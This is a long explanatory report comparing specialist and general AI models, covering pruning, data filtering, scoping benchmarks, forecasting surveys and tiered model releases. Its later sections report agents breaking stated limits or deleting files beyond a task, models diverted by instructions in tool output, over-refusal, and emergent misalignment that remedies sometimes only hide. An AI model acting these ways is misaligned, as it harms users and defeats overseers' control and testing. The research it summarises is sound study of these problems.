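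They then tested more natural tasks. In one test, networks had to recognise only the even digits in a set of handwritten digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruning a general digit-reader generally took fewer examples than distilling one or training a new network of the same size. It was also the only approach that reliably reached the target with fewer than 25 hidden neurons. In another test, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, to specialise in predicting the next piece of text in Python programs. For a given size and amount of data, a pruned and retrained model did better than a new model or one distilled from a larger Llama. This comparison leaves out the resources used to train the general model, so it is useful mainly to somebody who already has one.

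In one surprising Llama result, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that mattered least for Python, once both models had trained for a while afterwards. Python skill seems to be spread so widely that almost any large remnant of the network makes a good starting point. If the skill were concentrated in a few neurons, random cuts should have done more lasting damage.

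This also makes it doubtful that the pruned models were narrow. Michaud and colleagues tested them only on the target task and acknowledge that they didn't check whether other skills were gone. A model pruned for Python may therefore be smaller but still able to discuss Roman history. They add that a more sophisticated pruning method than their simple one might separate skills better, and that their language models could probably have been trained better. They also cite work by Cloud and colleagues on gradient routing, which addresses the problem during training by directing what a network learns from chosen data into chosen parts, so that a developer can remove those parts later.

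### Specialists and generalists today

Weather forecasting is a counterexample to Michaud and colleagues' starting claim that the most competent AI system in any particular field is now a general one. The US National Hurricane Center ranks a Google DeepMind model among its best tools, though the model can't do unrelated tasks such as writing a cover letter. Its three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, according to the news agency AFP in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). Michael Lowry reports in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) that up to early September it had predicted the paths of the season's storms better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days.

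AlphaFold is the best-known specialist, and biologists have kept building others. In *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками*, Губайловский describes ESM3, a 2024 model trained on 3.15 billion protein sequences. Researchers used it to create a fluorescent protein that matches its nearest known relative in only 58% of its sequence. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that a newer specialist, ESMFold2, has produced an open atlas that greatly enlarges the catalogue of known proteins.

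Weather forecasting and protein structure prediction favour specialists because both have large collections of consistent records and a well-defined thing to predict. Knowledge of an unrelated subject, such as contract law, would not improve the predictions. Forecasting the pharmacy's demand for flu vaccine is a similar problem on a smaller scale.

In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones. In 2024 two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. A year later Gemini Deep Think, a general language model, reached the gold-medal standard working from the problems in ordinary English. Breadth helps because a mathematician has to read other people's work, choose among many methods and write programs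 to test ideas. But general models have also had a great deal of mathematical training, which may account for much of their lead.

### Proteins as a test case

Protein design allows a closer comparison, because strong specialist models already existed when general models were first used for it in 2026. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. A common task is to design a small protein, called a binder, that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

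In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design protein structures and sequences using reasoning and code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported the laboratory results in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026). GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of binders for five targets. Specialist models then supplied the amino acid sequences and selected which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 bound to their targets, including at least one for each target.

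Another general model did well at a more basic task. In *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, Tu (2026) gave models the beginning of a protein and asked for the next amino acid. The 668 proteins came from bacteria and similar microbes that scientists have hardly studied, so models could not have learned the answers from research papers. To measure what a model had learned about the sequences themselves, Tu subtracted its accuracy on shuffled copies from its accuracy on the real proteins. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones.

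| Test | Specialist | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| New binders that worked in the laboratory | RFdiffusion: 19% | GPT-6.2, with specialists' help: 10.9% |
| Designs that met a structural brief, judged by computer | RFdiffusion: 27.8% | OpenAI's latest internal model: 43.7% |
| Advantage on real over shuffled proteins | ProGen3-3B: 32.5 points | Claude Fable 5.2: 45.1 points |

The specialist's advantage in the first row is larger than the figures show, because GPT-6.2 had specialist models to help it. However, RFdiffusion's 19% comes from its original paper, so the two rates were measured in separate experiments. The second row rests on computer checks alone, and GPT-6.2 itself scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. OpenAI's models did much better when they started from a protein that already worked. They redesigned the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies),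 and 128 of 182 new versions bound.

Anthropic reported a higher success rate for new binders in *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, saying that Claude designed working binders for 14 of 15 targets and that between 22% and 35% of the designs bound. But Claude did this by running specialist models, as Anthropic explains in *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), and could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Wilke (2026), in *Anthropic has not solved the peptide-binder design problem*, credits the high rate mainly to ESMFold2, which scored the candidates. Claude didn't choose that tool, because people had specified it in the prompt. Drexler now expects a very similar arrangement, in which a generalist coordinates specialists.

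Tu's result is the only one of these in which a general model clearly beats specialist models without using them, but breadth doesn't seem to be the cause. Models from OpenAI and Google, and seven models whose weights anyone can download, scored close to zero, although several are about as broad as Claude. The latest Claude models also did better on larger protein families, as models trained only on protein sequences do. Tu concludes that Anthropic trained them on such sequences in bulk. The Claude models could also predict proteins that scientists first made public in August 2026, after the models' training data ended, so they have not just memorised particular entries. A general model can therefore match a specialist if its developer gives it the specialist's data. Fable 5.2 may also be far larger than ProGen3-3B, which has 3 billion weights, and size might account for part of its lead.

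On this evidence, a developer can build an excellent specialist system that lacks broad skill when the task is to predict one kind of thing from plentiful data. For work that requires deciding what to try next, the leading systems are general, though they often depend on specialist systems for particular steps. It remains unclear whether a developer could have built a narrower system that makes these decisions equally well.

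### Leaving a subject out of training

A developer could also try to build a model that has most of a general model's breadth but lacks ability in one subject. This differs from training a model to decline tasks it can do.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with hacking. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test, in which models try to exploit real software flaws:

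| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3, even though Moonshot was trying to hold back its hacking skill. This is probably because hacking consists largely of skills Moonshot wanted to improve. Exploiting a flaw and fixing one both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does and trying until something works.

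Another possible reason is that Moonshot made its cuts only after pretraining. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. In that case, it would still have whatever K3 learned about hacking during pretraining, and the result would be a poor guide to what a model would be like if it had never read about the subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a more thorough omission. Researchers filtered the pretraining data to remove text that could help somebody make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous material, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also resisted learning the material during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of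 relevant text, more than ten times as much training as models with safeguards added after pretraining could resist.

Biology may have been easier to leave out of the training data than hacking would be. Much of the dangerous knowledge about pathogens consists of specific facts that a model doesn't need to write good Python or explain a tenancy agreement. Hacking is more like the composite parity task, because a developer can delete every example of hacking and still leave in examples of the skills that make it up. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also small by current standards, and a stronger model might work out more of what was missing.

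Even when leaving material out of training works, it limits what a model can do now much more than what it can learn to do. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when somebody put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool might look it up. Tu's results include a similar, unplanned case. GPT-6.2 appears never to have learned protein sequences in bulk and predicts the next amino acid barely better than chance, yet OpenAI has used it to design binders through reasoning and code.

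### Many stored skills or one general method

Michaud and colleagues end with the question behind all these experiments, which is whether a general model's ability comes from a large collection of separate skills or from a single method that it applies to everything. If each skill has its own circuit, meaning a set of connections that carries out one kind of task, a developer should be able to transfer the circuits for one job into a small model and get a specialist that does that job just as well. If the ability comes from a single method, a specialist would need that method too, and could then learn to do much else.

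The difficulty of pruning is weak evidence for a single method, because separate skills can be spread across the same neurons. In the parity networks, two unrelated families of tasks were hard to pull apart until the extra penalty separated them. Researchers would learn more by finding the best possible specialist of each size. If a small model could match a general one at diagnosing illness but failed at everything else, that would support separate skills. If specialists kept falling behind until they were as large and as broadly trained as the generalist, a single method would become more plausible.

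Stored knowledge and a general method should also produce different patterns of performance. A model that relies on stored knowledge does best where its training data was richest and gets worse quickly as problems become less familiar. Claude's results on protein families follow this pattern. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports the same pattern in general-purpose coding agents, which predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search databases of known proteins and far less accurately when they couldn't. The agents were barely better than chance at picking the best of their own attempts. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could work out a protein's shape as a human expert would, and concluded that such models rely on recall.

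A general method would instead show up as success on problems unlike anything in the training data. Astra's performance on unfamiliar games is some of the best evidence for this, and the filtered models' use of facts they had just read is similar evidence on a smaller scale. The two explanations are compatible. A strong chess player has memorized many openings and can also reason about positions that no book covers, and current models probably have some memorized knowledge and some general method.

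If so, a developer who wants a narrow product can remove some of the model's stored knowledge, but will find it much harder to remove the general methods it uses. The pharmacy's supplier could leave out the chemistry of nerve agents with little effect on the assistant's work at the counter. It couldn't remove the ability to follow written instructions, because the assistant needs that to handle a repeat prescription, and the same ability would help it follow instructions for something else.

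## How well general models keep to an assigned purpose

Even if a pharmacy can't remove its assistant's ability to do algebra, it can still try to stop the assistant from doing customers' homework. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) use the term "scoping" for making a general-purpose model do only the tasks that serve an assigned purpose and decline the rest. Companies have four main ways to do this, and each affects a different part of the product.

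| Method | At the pharmacy | What it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A system prompt tells the assistant to decline homework | The model's conduct, if it follows them |
| Further training | The supplier fine-tunes the model on examples of refusals | The model's conduct, and sometimes its present competence |
| Filters | A separate program blocks off-topic questions or answers | The product's conduct, whatever the model would have done |
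| Limits on tools and permissions | Nobody connects the assistant to the prescription records | What the product can do now |

A company uses these four methods to keep the product within the rules that define permitted use. They do little to change the model's learnable scope, since someone with access to the weights could still train it for other work.

### Teaching a model to decline

Yunis and colleagues at IBM compared several methods on small language models, most with 7 or 8 billion weights. They gave each model a purpose, such as judging whether film reviews were favourable, and measured how often it refused on-topic requests, off-topic requests like those in its training examples, and off-topic requests of a kind absent from its training. The last kind matters most on a public website, where customers can type anything.

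In one test, the purpose covered six kinds of language work, including summaries and dialogue, and the examples of refusals came only from mathematics and the execution of simple programs. One model, Mistral-7B, gave these results:

| Method | Refused proper requests | Refused familiar off-topic kinds | Refused new off-topic kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt alone | 10% | 70% | 42% |
| Fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% |
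| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% |

Circuit Breakers is a training method that changes the model's internal response to off-topic requests so much that the model can no longer answer them normally. A probe is a small classifier that filters requests based on the model's internal activity, without changing the model's weights.

The system prompt alone was inadequate. Fine-tuning did even worse on new kinds of request, probably because the model had learned to decline mathematics rather than to keep to its purpose. When the examples of refusals came from many kinds of task, fine-tuning was the best method. Yunis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe, and using Circuit Breakers, which is harder to set up, when varied examples aren't available. Most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples, and a developer could make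 the purpose quite precise, such as summarising only news.

Models that read pictures as well as text have shown the same weakness. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) assigned school subjects to four older such models. When the subject was biology, instructions alone led the models to refuse at most 2.5% of out-of-scope questions. Fine-tuning raised this to between 25.5% and 90.5%, depending on the model, and adjusting a model's internal activity while it ran raised it to about 95%. But without a mechanism to exempt in-scope questions, the same adjustment made the model refuse 97% of those too.

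### Twenty-one jobs and thousands of irrelevant questions

The larger models of 2025 followed instructions much better, though unevenly. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) wrote system prompts for 21 roles, including a bank helper, a medical scheduler and a human resources assistant. Each prompt listed what the assistant should and shouldn't handle, gave examples, and supplied a polite reply for everything else. They tested 20 open-weight models and six closed ones, which are available only through the developer's service.

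Lei and colleagues tested each role with 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones in English, and also gave the open models versions in Chinese and Hindi. The off-topic questions were factual multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark. The researchers also disguised each of these to look relevant to the role while asking for the same information.

The score combines two numbers. For GPT-5 in English, the calculation is:

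1. GPT-5 accepted 99.05% of proper questions.
2. It refused 98.38% of plain off-topic questions and 63.35% of disguised ones, an average of 80.87%.
3. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is twice their product divided by their sum: 2 × 99.05 × 80.87 / (99.05 + 80.87) = 89.04.

A model that answers everything or refuses everything scores zero on the harmonic mean, but would score 50 on an ordinary average.

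| Model | Accepted proper questions | Refused plain off-topic | Refused disguised off-topic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.81% | 95.14% | 95.24% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.76% | 99.90% | 99.19% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.05% | 98.38% | 63.35% | 89.04 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 99.52% | 25.47% | 1.62% | 23.84 |

Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model, behaved almost as if it had no assigned role. It answered three-quarters of the plain off-topic questions and nearly all the disguised ones.

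Claude and Gemini have almost the same score but would suit different businesses. Suppose 10,000 customers a day use the pharmacy's assistant and 200 of them openly ask something off-topic. At the rates in the table, Claude would answer about 10 of those 200 and turn away about 19 of the 9,800 customers with proper questions. Gemini would answer about one off-topic question every five days, but it would turn away more than 500 customers with proper questions every day. For a shop, Claude's mistakes do much less damage. A service that could do serious harm by answering off-topic questions might prefer Gemini.

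Lei and colleagues treat any off-topic answer as a loss of control, and as a sign that more serious safeguards might fail too. This interpretation goes further than their evidence, because the questions were harmless. Developers train models separately to refuse dangerous requests, so an assistant that answers an off-topic history question might still refuse to help forge a prescription. But one lapse did tend to lead to others within a conversation. Once Llama-3.3 70B had answered one disguised question in the human resources role, its refusal rate for other disguised questions fell from 69% to 3%.

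Adding a short reminder of the system prompt after each question raised Llama-3.3 70B's score from 54 to 95 and GPT-5's from 89 to 92. But Gemma-3 27B's score fell from 64 to 51, because with the reminder it accepted only 37% of the questions within its assigned purpose. A developer would have to test the reminder on each model before relying on it.

No OffTopicEval scores seem to exist for the leading models of 2026. The nearest newer evidence is from *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), which tested how well 32 model configurations obey higher-priority instructions when lower-priority text conflicts with them. Overall scores still varied widely, from 32.9% to 97.8%. These scores cover rules about format, confidentiality and tools as well as permitted topics, and aren't directly comparable with those of Lei and colleagues.

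The source of the conflict made a large difference. On average, models kept to the system's rules 84.6% of the time when a user challenged those rules. They kept to the user's task only 69.6% of the time when the conflicting instruction was in material returned by a tool, such as a web page. A pharmacy assistant that reads suppliers' websites can therefore be diverted by instructions on those sites, a risk it wouldn't face if it only answered customers' questions. When the conflict came from the user, models were worst at obeying restrictions on which tools they could call, which is a good reason to enforce those restrictions in software.

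### Agents with a goal and no permitted way to reach it

An agent that strays from its assigned purpose can delete a file or change somebody's account, whereas a chatbot only gives an unwanted answer. In *ScopeBench*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) used 30 tasks to test whether agents keep to stated limits. In each task, an agent examines a website for security flaws with the site owner's permission. The agent attempted each task once with no restrictions, to measure its capability, and separately under the limits, to measure its adherence. By design, the agent could reach the goal only by breaking those limits, so an agent that kept to them would have to stop without finishing.

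They repeated each version several times with eight models and graded the restricted runs in two steps. A program first checked whether the agent had reached the goal, which would prove a violation. If the agent hadn't, an AI judge searched the record of its actions for forbidden steps. The judge found 331 violations beyond the 227 that the program had proved.

| Model | Capability | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
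| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.1% | 70.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.1% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 67.8% | 42.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.4% | 65.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.4% | 60.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 12.2% | 75.6% |
| Trinity Large | 12.2% | 86.7% |

Adherence did not consistently rise with capability. Opus was more capable than Sonnet and kept to the limits twice as often, but the two weakest models had the best adherence. The correlation between capability and adherence was about −0.7 across the eight models, but this came mostly from the two weakest, which may often have been unable to get far enough to violate the limits. Among the other six it was about −0.2, which is close to no relationship for so few models.

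The adherence figures are probably a little low because the judge was too strict. A human expert agreed with only 36 of 50 violations it reported. Correcting for this raises Opus's figure to 77% and Sonnet's to 38%.

ScopeBench's tasks also make violations far more common than they would be in ordinary work, where an agent can usually finish a job without breaking any rule. Suppose a pharmacy's ordering agent breaks its limits in 30% of the jobs it can't otherwise finish and in 1% of the rest. If 2% of its jobs can't be finished within its limits, its overall violation rate is 0.02 × 30% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 1.6%. ScopeBench would measure only the 30% rate, which still matters because a medicine shortage could suddenly make many orders impossible to fill by approved means.

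*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful comparison because agents could complete all 500 of its tasks within their limits. When asked to tidy a folder, for example, some agents also deleted the only copy of important passwords. Sonnet 4.6, which broke the limits in about two-thirds of its ScopeBench runs, did so in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs here, depending on the software around it. Across all the models, the rates were 0.2% to 4.5% in a product that stops to ask the user before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products. The same model can therefore keep to its limits much more reliably in one product than in another.

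### Saying what the agent may do

Qu and colleagues also found that agents stray more when the prompt doesn't state their limits. Removing the statement of scope from otherwise identical prompts raised the rate of straying for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 0% to 17.1%. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) likewise reports that several kinds of agents and models overstepped when given harmless but vague instructions.

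In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues examined the permission checkers in three coding products. A permission checker is usually a second AI model that approves or blocks an agent's proposed actions so that the user doesn't have to. With the original requests, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions.

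Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that were in neither the request nor anything else the agent had read. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a series of experiments but didn't say whose files it could delete. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own, but it proposed deleting a colleague's and the checker approved. A human assistant might have made the same mistake, or might have asked whose files to delete.

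Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the permitted scope to each request and had the checkers judge the same actions again. This time the checkers approved 8–26% of out-of-scope actions, down from 67–92%, and blocked 2–3% of legitimate ones, down from 10–42%. When the three agents repeated 128 tasks each with the added sentence, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs.

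Stronger checking models did not consistently help. Two products made slightly more mistakes with a stronger model, and the third made far fewer only because the stronger model declined to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. Even a very capable checker can't apply a rule it hasn't been given.

The perfect result in the reruns depends on unusually good instructions. Yang and colleagues wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so the statements were complete and correct, which few users would manage for every request. The agents also had a permitted way to do each task. On ScopeBench, agents often broke equally explicit limits, and phrasing the limits as a formal set of rules made no consistent difference. Clear instructions seem to prevent most straying caused by guesswork but much less of the straying caused by pressure to finish.

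Models sometimes stray from their assigned purpose outside benchmarks too. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The cases the company had identified had minimal real-world impact.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior in areas that have nothing to do with the training. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure computer code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

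Other researchers have since produced the effect in many models, including by training them on wrong advice about medicine or other subjects. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause it. For 12 of these, they also trained a comparison model on the same questions with good answers, and found almost no increase in bad conduct. So the effect comes from the content of the answers, rather than from fine-tuning on one subject. A pharmacy that fine-tunes its assistant on accurate, approved answers probably faces little risk, but training it on careless advice about doses might make it behave badly on other subjects too. However, researchers have also caused the effect with examples that seem harmless individually.

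The size of the effect is hard to measure because earlier studies often used fewer than about fifty questions, and the rate of bad answers can change substantially with the AI judge or the cut-off for what counts as bad. Some bad answers may also occur because fine-tuning has made the model less competent. Domingues and colleagues controlled for this and measured eight kinds of conduct separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ greatly in which kinds had increased. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found the effect broad but uneven. They could partly predict a model's later answers from its internal activity before the narrow training, which suggests that the training builds on existing tendencies.

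Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the training strengthens a harmful persona that the model already learned. Others think the model infers a bad intention from the examples, or that the training process favours broad changes. Known remedies reduce the effect without removing it, and some only hide it, so that a model passes the usual tests but still misbehaves in particular contexts.

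Emergent misalignment is evidence that training a general model on a single job can affect more than how it does that job, but not that the model will take on tasks outside its assigned purpose. A pharmacy assistant with this fault might answer only questions about medicines, but answer them maliciously. Confining a model to a purpose also depends on training having broad effects. When fine-tuning on varied refusals works, it is because the model applies a few examples to requests it has never seen.

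### Whether generality makes scoping harder

Each ability a developer adds to a general model is one more that the model could use at the wrong time. In that sense, generality makes it harder to keep a model to its assigned purpose.

Keeping to an assigned purpose also takes ability. To decline a disguised question, a pharmacy's AI assistant has to work out what the customer is really asking and whether the pharmacy would want it to answer. In Lei and colleagues' tests, each company's leading model did better than its smaller one. Opus 4.1 scored 97 to Claude 3.5 Haiku's 60, Gemini 2.5 Pro 97 to Flash-Lite's 80, and GPT-5 89 to GPT-4o mini's 77. These models also differ in age and training, so the comparisons don't isolate the effect of ability. Within the Qwen-3 family, the two smallest models scored 31 and 17, but one with 8 billion weights slightly outscored one with 235 billion.

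Five of seven Qwen-3 models scored lower when they reasoned before answering, and the 32-billion-parameter model dropped from 72 to 34. Lei and colleagues suspect that a long chain of reasoning gives a model more opportunity to justify accepting a request. The other two models improved greatly.

Newer agents show no steady trend either. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares nine models with their successors on the same 40 scenarios. The violation rate fell in five cases and rose in four, with clear increases for the Grok and GPT models. *SABER* (2026) reports nearly perfect safety scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on most of nine benchmarks, but attributes part of this to excessive refusal, which a company could mistake for good scoping.

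Very weak models are bad at keeping to a role, so some general ability helps. Above that level, the developer's training, the clarity of the instructions and the surrounding software seem to matter more than further ability. None of these studies varied only the breadth of a model's skills. To test that, researchers would have to give the same refusal training to models with different ranges of skill and compare how often each one strayed from its role.

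The existing results bear on the last two steps of the argument against confinement. General systems sometimes act outside their assignments, at rates ranging from none in 384 runs to about two-thirds, depending on the model, the task and the instructions. Given these rates, the pharmacy could reasonably rely on a good model and a clear prompt to keep homework off its website, but not to protect its prescription records.

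## How the claim affects forecasts, products and law

Forecasters write about systems that don't exist yet, and legislators need rules that will still make sense several models later, so both have to assume something about how far general ability extends. A pharmacy, by contrast, can test its own AI assistant before deciding what to trust it with.

### Two dates for nearly the same event

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would outdo people, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A separate set of questions, which 774 people answered, was about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The 50% date for that was 2116.

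An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do everything a surgeon does, better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what remains of the job. The forecast date for automating all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, yet it is about 70 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because the question about occupations included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

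The order of the questions may have contributed. Before giving a date for all occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the job that is hardest to automate will probably give a late date. The phrase "every task" doesn't bring any particular difficulty to mind, and some people may have answered with the year they expected AGI, assuming that the rest would follow.

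Earlier surveys suggest that respondents do not follow the definitions closely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a similar gap among 352 researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that set a much lower bar, under which machines collectively had to be able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

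| Survey | What machines must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task | 2061 |
| 2016 | Every occupation | 2138 |
| 2019 | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | Every occupation | 2164 |
| 2023 | Every task | 2047 |
| 2023 | Every occupation | 2116 |

Dropping the hardest tenth of tasks moved the forecast date by one year, while rephrasing "every task" as "every occupation" moved it by 69 to 104 years. The surveys took place in different years, so the first comparison is rough. These dates are better evidence of how people answer such questions than of when the events will happen. The forecasts are also old, from a period when GPT-4 was the best-known model (2023).

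### How much depends on the word "every"

Suppose a forecaster divides all work into 100 tasks and thinks machines have a 99% chance of being able to do each one by 2040. If the tasks are independent, the chance that machines can do all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that they can do at least 90 is almost 100%. The same estimates therefore support a confident forecast or a doubtful one, depending on whether the forecast requires all 100 tasks or only 90.

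Now suppose that all 100 tasks depend on a single underlying skill, which has a 99% chance of arriving by 2040. Machines would then become able to do all the tasks at once, so the chance that they can do all 100 by 2040 is also 99%. A forecaster who believes that general intelligence brings every ability with it will therefore expect machines to do "every task" much sooner than one who thinks abilities are separate, even if they agree about each individual task. The strong common factor in benchmark scores supports the first view, though the uneven abilities of current models are evidence for the second.

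In his best-known forecast, Shane Legg, who devised the universal-intelligence formula with Hutter, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which he defines this as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His definition does not refer to every task. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and he expects it three to six years after minimal AGI.

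Legg's forecast is compatible with the survey's 2047, because he leaves out physical work and doesn't require minimal AGI to be cheaper than a person or better than an expert. A system could meet his definition in 2028 and still be unable to fit a boiler. His lower bar creates a difficulty, because somebody has to decide what most people typically do. In an older interview with Dwarkesh Patel, reproduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *2028 AGI, New Architectures, and Aligning Superhuman Models*, Legg said that measuring performance at one specific thing is much easier than measuring generality.

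### Ability and adoption

The survey question about occupations covered what machines could do, but readers of forecasts usually want to know what will happen to jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make this distinction central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate AI methods, the applications companies build with them, and the adoption of those applications, and argue that each progresses at its own speed.

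Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has become more general. They picture the history of computing as a ladder on which each step up reduces the effort of getting a computer to do a new task. Machines wired for one job are at the bottom, ordinary programmable computers come next, and language models that follow instructions in plain English are near the top. But more general technology doesn't by itself change how an organization such as a hospital works. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners who merely replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little, and the large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, particularly where mistakes are dangerous and regulators have to be satisfied.

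This is a strong objection to any forecast that goes directly from "can do every job" to "does every job". It is weaker where AI's builders are also its customers. An AI company doesn't need a licence to let a model write its code. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) cites a November estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If that is right, adoption in one industry makes new abilities arrive sooner, so a forecaster can't treat adoption and ability as fully separate.

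### What a forecast has to specify

Take the prediction that AI will replace pharmacists by 2035. It leaves at least five things open:

| Choice | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Checking prescriptions | Everything a pharmacist does, injections included |
| Standard | As good as the median pharmacist | Better than any pharmacist, and cheaper |
| System | Many specialised systems together | One system |
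| Readiness | Could learn the work, given data and a year | Can do it on delivery |
| Event | A successful trial | Most pharmacies use it |

Five choices with two answers each make 32 different forecasts. The weakest of these might come true while every pharmacist in the country still has a job. Two people could also bet against each other and both be right because, without ever realizing it, they were predicting different events.

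The choice between one system and many matters most for confinement. The word "collectively" in the 2019 survey means that a group of separate specialists can count, as does the word "systems" in OpenAI's charter, so the survey's results are not a forecast of a single mind that can do almost any job.

### One model, two products

AI companies already sell the same abilities under different rules. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run infrastructure. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has some of the safeguards lifted.

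Fable 5's safeguards automatically hand certain requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which lacks the reasoning ability to complete the dangerous ones, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). They do the same with some requests for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A user who persuades Opus to help still gets only Opus's level of skill. But if the safeguards miss a risky request, the stronger model answers it.

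The safeguards also inconvenience ordinary users. Anthropic set them cautiously and reported that they would sometimes catch harmless requests, although they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If they trigger in 4% of 100,000 sessions, and 100 of the 100,000 involve something truly dangerous, then at least 3,900 of the 4,000 interruptions affect people who were doing nothing wrong, who might include a hospital chemist.

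Anthropic kept the arrangement for later versions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September Fable 5.1 became generally available while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are again the same model. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

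The two products differ in the conduct that Anthropic's software allows and the use it permits, and the permitted use depends on who the customer is. So a company can sell a broad model but exclude a particular area of use. The pharmacy has nearly the opposite problem, because it wants to allow one small area and forbid everything else. Anthropic's method also depends on keeping control of the weights, since a thief who copied them could use the model's full abilities without applying for permission.

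### An AI prescriber with a short list

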